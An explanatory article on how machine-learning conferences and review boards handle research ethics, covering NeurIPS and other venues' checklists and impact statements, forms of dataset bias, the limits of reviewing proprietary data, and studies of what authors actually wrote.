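# Ethical review of machine-learning research and the difficulty of checking proprietary datasets for bias

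## What is ethical review of machine-learning research, and why does it reach into datasets?

Ethical review of machine-learning research is the practice of judging a study by the harm it may do as well as by its scientific merit. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The finished program is called a model, and the examples are its training data. Universities review some of this research before it begins, and the field's large conferences review much more of it when researchers submit their papers. Both kinds of reviewers eventually consider the data, because a model trained on lopsided examples tends to give lopsided results, and a paper's equations don't show how lopsided the examples were.

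### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

In machine learning, the publication that counts is usually the conference paper, rather than the journal article as in many other sciences, and a few conferences decide a good part of what the field reads. One of the largest is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which drew 1,354 people in 2010 and about 26,000 in 2025, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). In 2025 it received 21,575 papers, used 21,921 technical reviewers and accepted 5,290 papers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the acceptance rate as 24.52 percent, on par with earlier years. A sister conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, works on a similar scale, with 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026).

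A reviewer is a fellow researcher who reads a few anonymous papers and scores each one. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, leads the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Program chairs run the whole process and make the final decisions. Authors can reply to the reviews in writing before the decision, and this reply is called the rebuttal. In the NeurIPS (2026) calendar, reviewers had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, and authors had five days in July for the rebuttal. Authors may report new results in it, but under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook they may not revise the paper or attach files, so reviewers mostly judge the paper as it was submitted.

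Conferences have added several ethics checks to this process. An ethics checklist is a fixed list of questions on research practice and societal impact that authors answer when they submit. In an impact statement, they describe the possible effects of their research on society. A technical reviewer or area chair who has ethical concerns about a paper can raise an ethics flag, which leads to an ethics review, a second review by people the conference recruited for their knowledge of ethics, law, privacy or fairness. Not every conference has a separate ethics review. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), which represents computing researchers in the United States, lists simpler arrangements in which the ordinary reviewers or senior members such as area chairs consider the ethics themselves. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, about one for every 34 submissions. When NeurIPS (2023)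 advertised for ethics reviewers, it listed the provenance and quality of data first among the fields of expertise it wanted.

### What an institutional review board leaves out

Institutional review boards (IRBs) were reviewing research ethics long before conferences were. An IRB is a committee that reviews research on human subjects before it starts. In the United States, most boards follow the Common Rule, the federal policy set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or forbid it. Before approving a study, the board must find, among other things, that the researchers keep risks to subjects low, choose subjects fairly and seek informed consent.

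They must also find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. But under the rule (section 46.111), the IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained". The regulation's example is an influence on public policy. This limit matters a great deal for machine learning. Suppose a university team photographs volunteers to train a face-recognition program. The board will ask whether the volunteers consented and how the team stores the pictures. It should leave aside the chance that a police force will one day use the program to identify people at a protest.

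The exclusion can be defended, because a committee that knows how to protect volunteers has no special skill in forecasting politics, and letting it stop research over distant uses would give it a lot of power. But the exclusion is uneven, because the board counts the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour without counting the harm that others may do with it. The Justice Department's copy of the rule had the same exclusion in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

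Much machine-learning research never reaches that weighing. Suppose the team scrapes its photographs, using a program to copy them from public websites, instead of recruiting volunteers. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person with whom the investigator interacts, or about whom the investigator obtains or uses identifiable private information. Copying a picture involves no interaction, and a publicly posted picture is hardly private, since the definition depends on what a person can reasonably expect to stay unobserved or unpublished. Even if the material does count as identifiable private information, the rule exempts secondary research on it if it is publicly available, or if the investigators record it so that they cannot readily identify anyone and do not try to.

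The policy also covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it generally doesn't apply to research that a company funds itself. Universities have some latitude too. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's policy *DHHS Regulations*, updated in August 2026, the university's board applies the federal criteria to federally supported studies and may adapt them for other minimal-risk research. Researchers can therefore present a dataset of several million faces at a conference without any board having reviewed it.

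Computing conferences faced this problem before machine learning made it acute. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) describe a study of internet censorship submitted in 2015 to SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. The researchers had tested access to websites through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the program committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the ethical controversy. The committee had recognized the problem, but the field had no agreed norm for resolving it. The next proposal went beyond the treatment of people during a study to address how research affects everyone else afterwards.

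### From a proposal in 2018 to a code in 2023

Twelve researchers connected with the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed a small change to peer review in *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018). Reviewers would require every paper and grant proposal to discuss all reasonable impacts, positive and negative, and to support the discussion with references. The researchers compared their field to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. As a first test of "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant press coverage.

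They thought conferences should still publish a paper likely to do more harm than good, preferably with an account of the laws or further inventions that might make the benefits outweigh the harm. They also thought grant reviewers should be much stricter with such projects, because taxpayers need not fund research that will hurt them, and that universities should hold a record of antisocial projects against a researcher who seeks a job or promotion.

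Hecht and colleagues answered the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technique by arguing that authors already face this uncertainty when they forecast benefits. This is a good reason to treat benefits and harms even-handedly, but not a reason to trust either forecast. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, which they considered better than saying nothing.

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea two years later. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the new wording. Authors had to include a statement of the broader impact of their work, covering its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, both positive and negative. The conference could also reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, a power that the 2018 authors had not asked for.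 The grounds included "data that create or reinforce unfair bias", so ethical review at NeurIPS applied to datasets from its first year. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers went to ethics advisers in 2020. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

The stand-alone statement was required for one year. Some authors had told the 2021 program chairs that they wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss harms. The chairs therefore replaced the statement with a list of questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, which they announced in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the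 chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

In the same year, a committee that included legal scholars and machine-learning researchers wrote the first public guidelines on what the conference would treat as an ethical problem. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, asked authors to comment on whether their data might encode, contain or exacerbate bias against people of a particular gender, race or sexuality. A Code of Ethics followed in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, called it an initial version that would change with the field. In NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), the organisers openly borrowed the 2018 proposal's remark that researchers can no longer "simply assume" that their work does good on balance.

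### Four forms of dataset bias

A dataset is biased when it systematically includes, omits or describes groups of people in ways that can lead to unfair results. These groups usually share a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or ethnicity for which the law or a conference's code restricts unfair treatment. Bias can enter a dataset in several ways, and an examiner needs different evidence to find each one.

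The most obvious kind of bias is having too few examples of some group. A hospital might train a model on 10,000 photographs of moles, of which only 200 show dark skin. The model might be right 98 percent of the time on light skin and 70 percent on dark skin. Its overall accuracy on a similar set of photographs would then be 0.98 × 98 + 0.02 × 70, or about 97.4 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. To find it, somebody has to count the patients by skin tone and compare the count with the population the hospital serves.

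A dataset can also include many members of a group but show them only in certain contexts. If the captions in an image dataset nearly always pair "nurse" with women and "surgeon" with men, an image generator trained on it will tend to draw surgeons as men. Counting the women and men would not reveal this bias, since the dataset may contain as many of one as the other, so the examiner has to check which words and images occur together.

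Labels, the answers that human annotators attach to examples for a model to learn, can also introduce bias. Annotators might label remarks in an ethnic dialect as rude more often than the same remarks in standard English, and a moderation model trained on those labels would delete more of the dialect. This could happen even if the sample of remarks were fair. To trace the fault, a reviewer would want to know who the annotators were and what instructions they had.

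Finally, developers discard some of the material they collect. A filter that drops every web page containing a word from a list of sexual terms will remove pornography, but also health advice for gay men. The finished dataset holds no trace of the removed pages, so someone could read all of it and still overlook the loss. The evidence of that loss is in the filter's rules and the discarded pages.

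### Access to the data, and audits of data and of models

How much of this evidence an outsider can get depends first on access to the dataset. Anyone can download an open dataset. A gated dataset, a common arrangement for medical records, is available to people who apply and accept conditions. A proprietary dataset, also called an internal dataset in conference rules, is held by a company, and outsiders may not inspect or copy it. Access is separate from the quality of documentation. A datasheet is a structured document that describes how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is fit for. A company could publish a thorough datasheet for data it never releases, and many people put data online with little explanation of where it came from.

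A dataset audit examines the data themselves to answer stated questions, such as how many of the moles in a dataset are on dark skin. A model audit studies what the finished program does. In a black-box audit, the tester uses only the model's inputs and outputs. She might send a lender's model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and find that the men score 640 on average and the women 610. The fairness gap, the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups, is then 30 points.

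This finding matters, especially to women who want a loan, but it doesn't show the cause. The lender's records may contain too few women, or past loan officers may have labelled them as bad risks. A model that shows no bias in testing may still have been trained on biased data, because developers can train it further until the bias stops showing up in its answers. Some methods work back from a model to its data. Membership inference, for example, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data, but results about single items are far from enough to count who is missing.

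The direct approach for a conference is to have somebody examine the data. NeurIPS applies its code's rules on privacy, consent, withdrawn datasets, licences and representativeness to both public and internal datasets. In a separate item on bias and fairness, it asks authors to consider any suspected biases in the contents of their datasets and to inspect the datasets for bias against people with protected characteristics.

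An author who works for the company can carry out that inspection, but a reviewer cannot repeat it. Authors may upload data with a submission but do not have to, and the file may not exceed 100 megabytes, which is one ten-thousandth of a one-terabyte dataset. Reviewers do not have to open what the authors upload. They can flag the paper, and an ethics reviewer can then ask the authors about the dataset, but the people who hold the data will be the ones answering, in writing.

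## What do the checklists and impact statements ask, and who decides?

Authors give their first written answers about a dataset before any reviewer reads the paper. At NeurIPS they do this in the ethics checklist, where the standard is the conference's Code of Ethics. The paper may then be flagged and given an ethics review, and the authors may reply before the program committee decides.

### What the NeurIPS code demands

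The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook starts with harm that researchers may cause during their work. They must pay participants at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where the work takes place, and they must follow their institution's procedures for research on people. If it has no formal procedures, they can hold an informal review among colleagues. Authors who build a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. Researchers should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it.

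The code then covers what others may do with the results, and it includes a few outright bans. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Most of the other items are duties to think and to report. Researchers should consider, for example, whether their technology could shut people out of health care, education or credit, and they should tell readers about the consequences they know of or expect. Measures for reducing harm, such as documenting the data and controlling access to a risky model, are listed as proposals, so an author who names a risk and does little about it has broken few of the rules.

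### The author's checklist

The checklist comes with the paper template that authors must use. The 2026 NeurIPS version has sixteen questions. Nine are mainly about scientific reporting, such as proofs, error bars, computing time and the use of language models in the method. The other seven, numbers 9 to 15, are about ethics, data and people. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify every answer, even "N/A", in one or two sentences. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing.

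Authors may answer "No" if they give a proper reason, such as being unable to find the licence of a dataset they used. In general, neither "No" nor "N/A" is a ground for rejection, although according to the template, reviewers will take a "No" badly on a few scientific questions, such as whether the abstract matches the results. "N/A" can mean either "not applicable" or "not available", so an author with no licence to report and an author who never found out what the licence was could give the same answer. Reviewers have to use the justification to tell them apart.

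Question 9 is whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the Code of Ethics, and here "N/A" means the authors have not read the code. Question 10, on broader impacts, is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why their work has no societal impact or why the paper leaves it out. Authors should consider what could happen when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when somebody misuses it. But they need to point out a harmful application only if there is a direct path to it. In the template's example, authors may legitimately mention that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but they need not mention that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could help people train such generators faster.

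Question 11 concerns safeguards for the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The template's examples include image generators and scraped datasets. Question 12 is whether the authors credit the owners of existing code, data and models, and whether they state and respect the licence. Question 13 is whether new assets, meaning code, data or models that the paper introduces, are "well documented", with the documentation alongside them. Under its guidelines, the paper should also discuss how the people behind the material gave consent.

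The last two questions in this group deal with crowdsourcing and human subjects. Under question 14, authors should include the full instructions they gave to participants, any applicable screenshots, and details of pay. Question 15 covers the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether an IRB or an equivalent body approved the study. The code ties pay to the region where the work takes place, while the checklist refers to the country of "the data collector", which a company could read as its own country or the annotator's.

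None of the sixteen questions is specifically about dataset bias. The code contains the duties to inspect the data for bias and to report how representative they are, so a single "Yes" to question 9 covers both, along with consent, privacy, surveillance and everything else in the code.

### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can all read the checklist, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to treat it as one factor in their evaluation. The review form also has a field for ethical concerns. A reviewer who wants an expert's opinion ticks one or more of eight kinds of major concern, which include "data quality and representativeness" and "discrimination, bias, and unfairness", and the paper then goes to ethics review. A reviewer who is already sure of the problem ticks a different box, describes the problem in the review and leaves it to the area chair, so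 the most obvious violations may never reach an ethics reviewer. The NeurIPS handbook's example of a problem a reviewer can be sure of is a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier.

Reviewers who flag an ethical concern should not also lower the paper's score for it before the ethics review. Ethics still affects the ordinary scores, which run from 1 to 6. A paper should have no unaddressed ethical considerations to earn a 5 or a 6, and the handbook lists unaddressed ethical considerations as one example of what deserves a 1. Low scores given partly on ethical grounds can therefore lead to a paper's rejection even if no one flagged it.

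Each NeurIPS ethics reviewer takes up to five papers. In the 2026 schedule, the main ethics review period ran from 6 to 20 July, and emergency requests could arrive until 13 August. Ethics reviewers generally do not know who the authors are. They comment on risks and harms in light of the code and recommend changes that would reduce them. The authors, technical reviewers and area chair see these comments but not the ethics reviewer's name, and NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers.

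Authors can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may not include links, except to anonymous code that a reviewer has asked for. Authors writing about private photographs can therefore describe a sample of them in the reply but cannot show it. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, and afterward the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors.

The area chair then discusses the recommendation with a senior area chair, and the program chairs settle difficult cases. Ethics reviewers advise but cannot reject papers. According to NeurIPS, the program committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it gave authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. On the review form, however, reviewers are told to flag only concerns that would justify rejection if true. These two statements are consistent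 only if authors can fix most of the problems that ethics reviewers confirm.

If the committee accepts the paper, NeurIPS publishes it with the final checklist and the ordinary reviews. The ethics review becomes public only if the authors choose, so readers may see a revised checklist answer without the objection that led to it. NeurIPS can investigate a breach of the code even after publication and can revoke the paper's published status.

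### The rules at four other venues

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires an impact statement, a rule similar to the one NeurIPS dropped after 2020. Authors who see nothing unusual to report may use a ready-made statement saying that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its many potential consequences "must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warn that the use of this statement will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper.

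In ICML's *Research Ethics*, the organisers expect authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. Authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods, but their impact statement must address any copyrighted material in their datasets. Papers on many image generators therefore cannot use the ready-made text.

Area chairs have a larger role in handling ethics flags at ICML than at NeurIPS. An ICML area chair can dismiss a flag, handle the problem with the authors and reviewers, or ask for a full ethics review, which normally produces two reports. If the ethics reviewers find a problem that no revision can fix, one of the ethics chairs adds a third opinion, and the program chairs decide.

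ICLR requires authors to read and acknowledge its Code of Ethics, but the ethics statement is optional. It compensates by making every submission and its reviews public, even if the paper is rejected, and by letting any logged-in reader comment under their own name during the discussion phase. Authors can also revise the paper during this phase, so an ethical objection can lead to changes before the decision.

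Several conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, share one reviewing service, ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics) Rolling Review. Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* has more specific questions about data than the NeurIPS checklist. Authors must say, for example, whether they documented the demographic groups that a dataset represents, whether they checked it for offensive content and for information that identifies people, and where the annotators came from. Under the checklist, approval by an ethics board does not excuse authors from discussing their work's effects on society. As at NeurIPS, authors may answer "No" if they give a reason.

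ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers or action editors (who do the work of area chairs) to justify flagging a paper for ethics review. The ethics chairs then consider the paper and pass it to ethics reviewers if necessary. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* call for at least two to three weeks for this work.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* also limit what an ethics reviewer may object to. The reviewer should tie each objection to the ACL's code, or at least to something the community agrees is an issue, and suggest a remedy. One sample review says only that a paper will lead to biases in medical diagnosis. The guidelines call this a good problem statement but an incomplete review, because it doesn't name the relevant part of the code or suggest a remedy. They also define a substantial issue as an increased risk of harm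 "outside the current norms" of the field. Under that definition, a reviewer would struggle to object to a bad practice that everyone in the field shares.

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is smaller and focuses on the social effects of computing, but FAccT (2026) makes the statements on ethical considerations and adverse impacts optional. Reviewers have a checkbox for ethical concerns, and the program chairs study each flagged paper themselves before deciding whether to bring in more reviewers. They weigh a paper's ethical soundness just as they weigh its methods.

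| Venue in 2026 | What authors submit | Where it stands | Within the page limit? | Public? | If missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist, compulsory | After the references and any appendices | No | Yes, the final version with an accepted paper | Missing: rejection without review. Misleading: possible loss of publication if the authors broke the code |
| ICML | Impact statement, compulsory except for position papers | Separate section before the references | No | Yes, in both the original and final versions of an accepted paper | Missing: possible rejection without review. Knowingly inaccurate: forbidden, with possible sanctions |
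| ICLR | Ethics statement, optional | End of the main text, before the references | No, but one page at most | Yes, even if the paper fails | Missing: no penalty. Misleading: reviewers can raise a possible breach of the code |
| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist, compulsory; ethics section, optional | Checklist in the submission form, later an appendix; ethics section after the conclusion | No | Yes, with an accepted paper | Rejection without review for systematic failure to justify answers, and possibly for misleading ones |
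| FAccT | Ethics and impact statements, optional | End of the paper | No, but one extra page at submission for all such statements | Yes, in the final version of a paper in the proceedings | Missing: no penalty. Misleading: possible rejection for breach of the ACM code |

ACL began publishing checklists only recently. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the practice for one large language-processing conference and those that followed, in the hope that authors would answer more carefully if others could read their answers. ICML goes further for accountability by publishing the originally submitted paper next to the final one, so readers can see whether the authors changed their account of the harms during review.

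FAccT and ICLR are stricter about authors' own use of AI than about their forecasts of harm. FAccT requires every author to include a statement on generative AI, even if they used none, and may reject a paper without review if its authors hide such use. For its 2027 conference, ICLR also requires a statement on AI use but still only recommends one on ethics. Such a rule appears hard to enforce. FAccT's program chairs, reflecting on the 2026 process, report that some reviewers suspected authors of using language models without disclosing it, and that some had to spend time policing the rule instead of discussing the research. FAccT could hold authors to their statements but had no systematic way to check whether they were true.

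### An image generator and a convergence theorem

Suppose researchers at a photo-sharing company train an image generator on 40 million captioned photographs from its users. Paid annotators wrote some of the captions. The company will release the model but not the photographs, and the researchers submit a paper to NeurIPS. The table gives a weak and a good answer to each relevant question, with invented details.

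| Question | Weak answer | Good answer | What a reviewer could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Open data and code | No. The data are proprietary. | No. Our users' terms forbid us to share the photographs. Appendix A explains how we collected and filtered them, and we attach the training code. | The code, yes. Whether Appendix A is accurate, no. |
| 9. Code of Ethics | Yes. We follow the code. | Yes. Section 3 covers consent and privacy, and counts the women and men in photographs captioned with each of 50 occupations. | That the counts are there, yes. That they are right, no. |
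| 10. Broader impacts | Yes. Our model will help artists, but bad actors could misuse it. | Yes. Section 6 discusses faked pictures of real people. It also reports that 88 of 100 images made for the prompt "a surgeon" showed men. | The discussion, yes. The 88 images, only with access to the model. |
| 11. Safeguards | N/A. The model is for research only. | Yes. Users must apply for access, and a filter refuses prompts that name living people. Section 7 reports how often the filter fails. | That the authors have a plan, yes. The failure rate, only with access to the system. |
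| 12. Licences | Yes. We own the data. | Yes. Appendix B gives the licence of the public model we started from, and reprints the terms under which users uploaded their photographs. | The public model's licence, yes. The users' terms, no. |
| 13. New assets | N/A. We do not release the photographs. | Yes. Appendix C documents the model and includes a datasheet for the photographs. | That both documents exist, yes. That the datasheet is accurate, no. |
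| 14. Crowdsourcing | Yes. We paid the annotators fairly. | Yes. Appendix D reprints the instructions, with screenshots. We paid a fifth more than the local minimum wage. | The text of the instructions, yes. The pay, no. |
| 15. Approval for work with people | N/A. We did not study people. | Yes. An ethics board approved the captioning work. We warned annotators about upsetting pictures and let them skip any picture. | The warning, if Appendix D includes it. The approval, no. |

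The good answers are much more useful because they give a reviewer something definite to question. If Section 3 counts women and men but omits skin tone, she can ask why. She still can't recount the photographs. Because review is anonymous, the authors must also hide their employer's name, so she can't look up the company's terms of use. They must also leave out which institution's board approved the captioning work.

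Two of the weak answers are wrong under the template's own definitions. The authors cannot answer "N/A" to question 15, because paid captioning counts as crowdsourcing, or to question 13, on documentation, because they are releasing a model. If they kept both the model and the photographs private, "N/A" would be correct for question 13, since that answer is for papers that release no new assets. Under the code, researchers should still describe their dataset or model in a structured document, even if they don't release it. But question 13 would no longer apply to the photographs, which outsiders are least able to examine.

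A good answer can also leave less room for results. The sections it points to count towards the page limit unless the authors move them to an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read.

A paper that proves a convergence theorem is far easier to check. It might show that, under certain assumptions, the error of a training procedure after *k* steps is at most *C*/*k*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. Question 3, on whether the paper gives all its assumptions and a complete and correct proof, matters most here, and a reviewer can settle it from the paper alone. Under the NeurIPS guidelines for theory papers, she should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in the result, but she need not check every line and should not mark the paper down for a lack of experiments.

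The theorem's authors can answer "N/A" to questions 11 to 15 if they used no one else's data or code, released nothing and recruited no participants. They can also answer "N/A" on broader impacts if they explain that the result has no direct path to a particular use. At ICML, they could paste in the ready-made impact statement. If a reviewer flagged the paper because someone might one day use the procedure to train a harmful model, the area chair could dismiss the flag without further discussion under ICML's instructions.

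## What do authors write when they are asked about harms?

Real answers are often much less detailed than the good answers invented above for the photo-sharing company. The newest evidence comes from EMNLP 2025, the language-processing conference that began publishing its authors' checklists that year. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of these checklists, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for papers with a narrower contribution or a less exhaustive evaluation.

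Each checklist has 23 questions, which makes 73,922 answers in total. Five of the questions are parent questions, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and the other 18 are follow-ups, such as how the authors recruited and paid them. Software converted the files to text, and a language model read the tick boxes. Jinnath and Zhao compared the output with the original files for 71 papers and found three errors in 2,911 items, so the raw counts are probably reliable.

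They report that 53 percent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, that 44.9 percent of the justifications for a "no" were poor, and that 15.5 percent of main-track papers contained a contradiction. All three figures need careful interpretation.

### How many EMNLP authors dismissed the risks?

The 53 percent comes from a question on whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers in the main track, or 12 percent of the papers. The rest of the 53 percent, about 740 papers or 41 percent of the track, must have answered "N/A".

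"N/A" can be a legitimate answer. ACL Rolling Review's guidance expects many papers to be foundational and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. A paper on the grammar of relative clauses might have no such path. Some of the 740 answers were surely evasions, but a ticked box doesn't show which ones. "N/A" also takes the least effort, because a "yes" needs a section number and a "no" needs a reason. NeurIPS requires authors to justify all three answers.

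A "no" means only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, but Jinnath and Zhao treat it as a claim that the work has none. They stress that one in six authors who answered "no" gave no reason. One in six of 223 is about 38 papers, or 2 percent of the main track. A paper without annotators has nothing to report about their pay, yet Jinnath and Zhao also take it as a sign of neglect that authors answered "yes" far less often to the questions about annotators and human subjects than to the rest.

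Jinnath and Zhao counted the words in the justifications for 2,074 "no" answers from the main track. They classed 213 empty justifications and 721 of one to ten words as failures. An empty justification is a failure, but a short one may be good. Their own appendix offers as a model an eight-word justification that would fail their test: "The artifacts are used with their original license."

A long answer can also be useless. In the NeurIPS checklist for *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025), the twenty-word justification on broader impacts repeats that the paper discusses positive and negative ones and adds only "especially in the resource limited application". It would still pass a ten-word minimum. Jinnath and Zhao concede that ten words can be enough, and they want people to grade the answers in future work. Until the answers are graded, the safest figure is the 10 percent that were empty.

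They count it as a contradiction when authors answer "yes" to a follow-up question after ruling out its parent question. They found at least one contradiction in 281 main-track papers (15.5 percent) and in 18.1 percent of Findings papers, or about 16.6 percent of the whole collection. The abstract gives 6 percent of all checklists, which matches no figure in the body of the paper and is probably an error.

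Most of these contradictions look like careless form-filling. In 171 main-track papers, the authors said they hadn't used or created any code, data or models, then answered "yes" to a follow-up question about them. The submission form could prevent this by disabling the follow-up questions, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend. The 77 papers with a contradiction about annotators or human subjects are more worrying. If the authors say that they had no participants and also that an ethics board approved the study, a reviewer can't tell which answer is wrong.

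The "yes" answers got less scrutiny. Jinnath and Zhao call 132 checklists problematic because their authors repeatedly cited the same few sections, although the ACL guidance expressly allows several answers to point to one section. They also noticed a more serious problem, which they didn't count: some authors who answered "yes" on risks cited a limitations section that covered only technical details. About 850 main-track papers have a "yes" on risks, and nobody has yet checked how many of them actually discuss risks.

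### What NeurIPS authors wrote in 2020

The NeurIPS impact statements of 2020 are better evidence of what researchers think about harm, because authors had to write a passage instead of ticking a box. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

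NeurIPS had told authors that they could declare the section not applicable. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185 papers, or 10 percent, as opting out. They found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs, so a stricter or more lenient reader could have put the rate anywhere from 7 to 11 percent. Opt-out rates differed between fields by much more than that.

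| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote something, even though the conference did not require it. The opt-out rate varied less by where the authors worked. It was 11 percent for papers by academics alone, 9 percent for mixed teams and 7 percent for companies alone, though the last figure is based on only eight papers. Statements by all-American teams averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for those from Chinese institutions. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ, but also that some authors find it harder to write in English.

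Length is a poor measure of quality here, as it is at EMNLP. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms, and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, respectively. They call this a crude proxy because an author may predict a use in health care as a benefit without using any of the listed words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 randomly chosen statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. One of the three researchers sorted passages into themes and regularly discussed the sorting with the other two. They stopped at 300 because new statements were adding little new information.

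Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 90 statements, followed by bias (72), robustness and reliability (64) and privacy (58). The environment came up in 30, jobs and working life in 19, and the media, mostly misinformation, in 18. Efficiency is mainly a technical merit, and authors did not always explain whom a faster method would help. Some statements only repeated the paper's technical contributions.

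"Bias" had several meanings too. Some authors meant discrimination, some meant statistical error, and in some cases the researchers couldn't tell which they meant. Few who mentioned biased datasets defined the term. One team explained that genetic risk scores work better for people of European ancestry because most of the underlying studies had recruited Europeans. Another gave no information about its data in writing that it did "not leverage biases in the data".

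Nearly two thirds of the statements (193) mentioned who might be affected. This count is generous because it includes references to other researchers and to whole domains such as health care. Although NeurIPS had explicitly asked for "future societal consequences", only 31 statements (10.3 percent) mentioned when effects might occur, and those seldom did more than contrast immediate effects with later ones. Authors were also vague about responsibility, and only 72 statements named or implied someone who should act.

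Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their impact statement. Several things besides indifference could explain this. The requirement was new, the official guidance was thin, and many authors learned they had to write a statement when their research was nearly finished. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably conclude that one year is too little to judge what impact statements could achieve.

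### Music papers and the wording of the request

What authors write also depends on what a venue requests, as Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) found in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, which compared two music conferences and a set of prominent papers. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offered an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Six reported only that an ethics board had approved the project, and two more did not discuss the ethical effects of their work. The other 29, or 22 percent of all 133 papers, gave some account of possible harm. The most common harm was copyright infringement (13 papers), followed by lost work for musicians and others in the trade (8). Three papers mentioned the climate.

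NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement, and 49 of the 50 papers on AI in 2024 and 2025 had one. The instructions list funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, and many authors wrote a single paragraph on the items that applied to them. The statements contained little discussion of harm, although some authors discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers.

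Of the 25 prominent papers, 13 had an ethics statement. Two of these mentioned copyright infringement, and none mentioned the environment. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of discussing copyright, since 20 of the 25 papers had at least one author from industry. This is plausible, but 13 statements is a small sample, and they picked some of the 25 papers themselves. Six of the statements did discuss the lawful acquisition of data, often to defend the authors' own conduct. The team behind Moûsai, a music generator, disclosed that it had copied about 50,000 songs from Spotify and argued that this was legal. The paper on VampNet, another model, trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs, had no ethics statement.

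### Free text, checklists and box-ticking

A free-text statement shows which harms the authors thought of, and a large collection of statements shows which ones a field tends to overlook. But an omission is hard to interpret, because authors who do not mention privacy may have considered it and found no problem, or may never have thought of it. With a checklist, every author gets the same questions about licences, consent and pay, and readers can see which ones were skipped.

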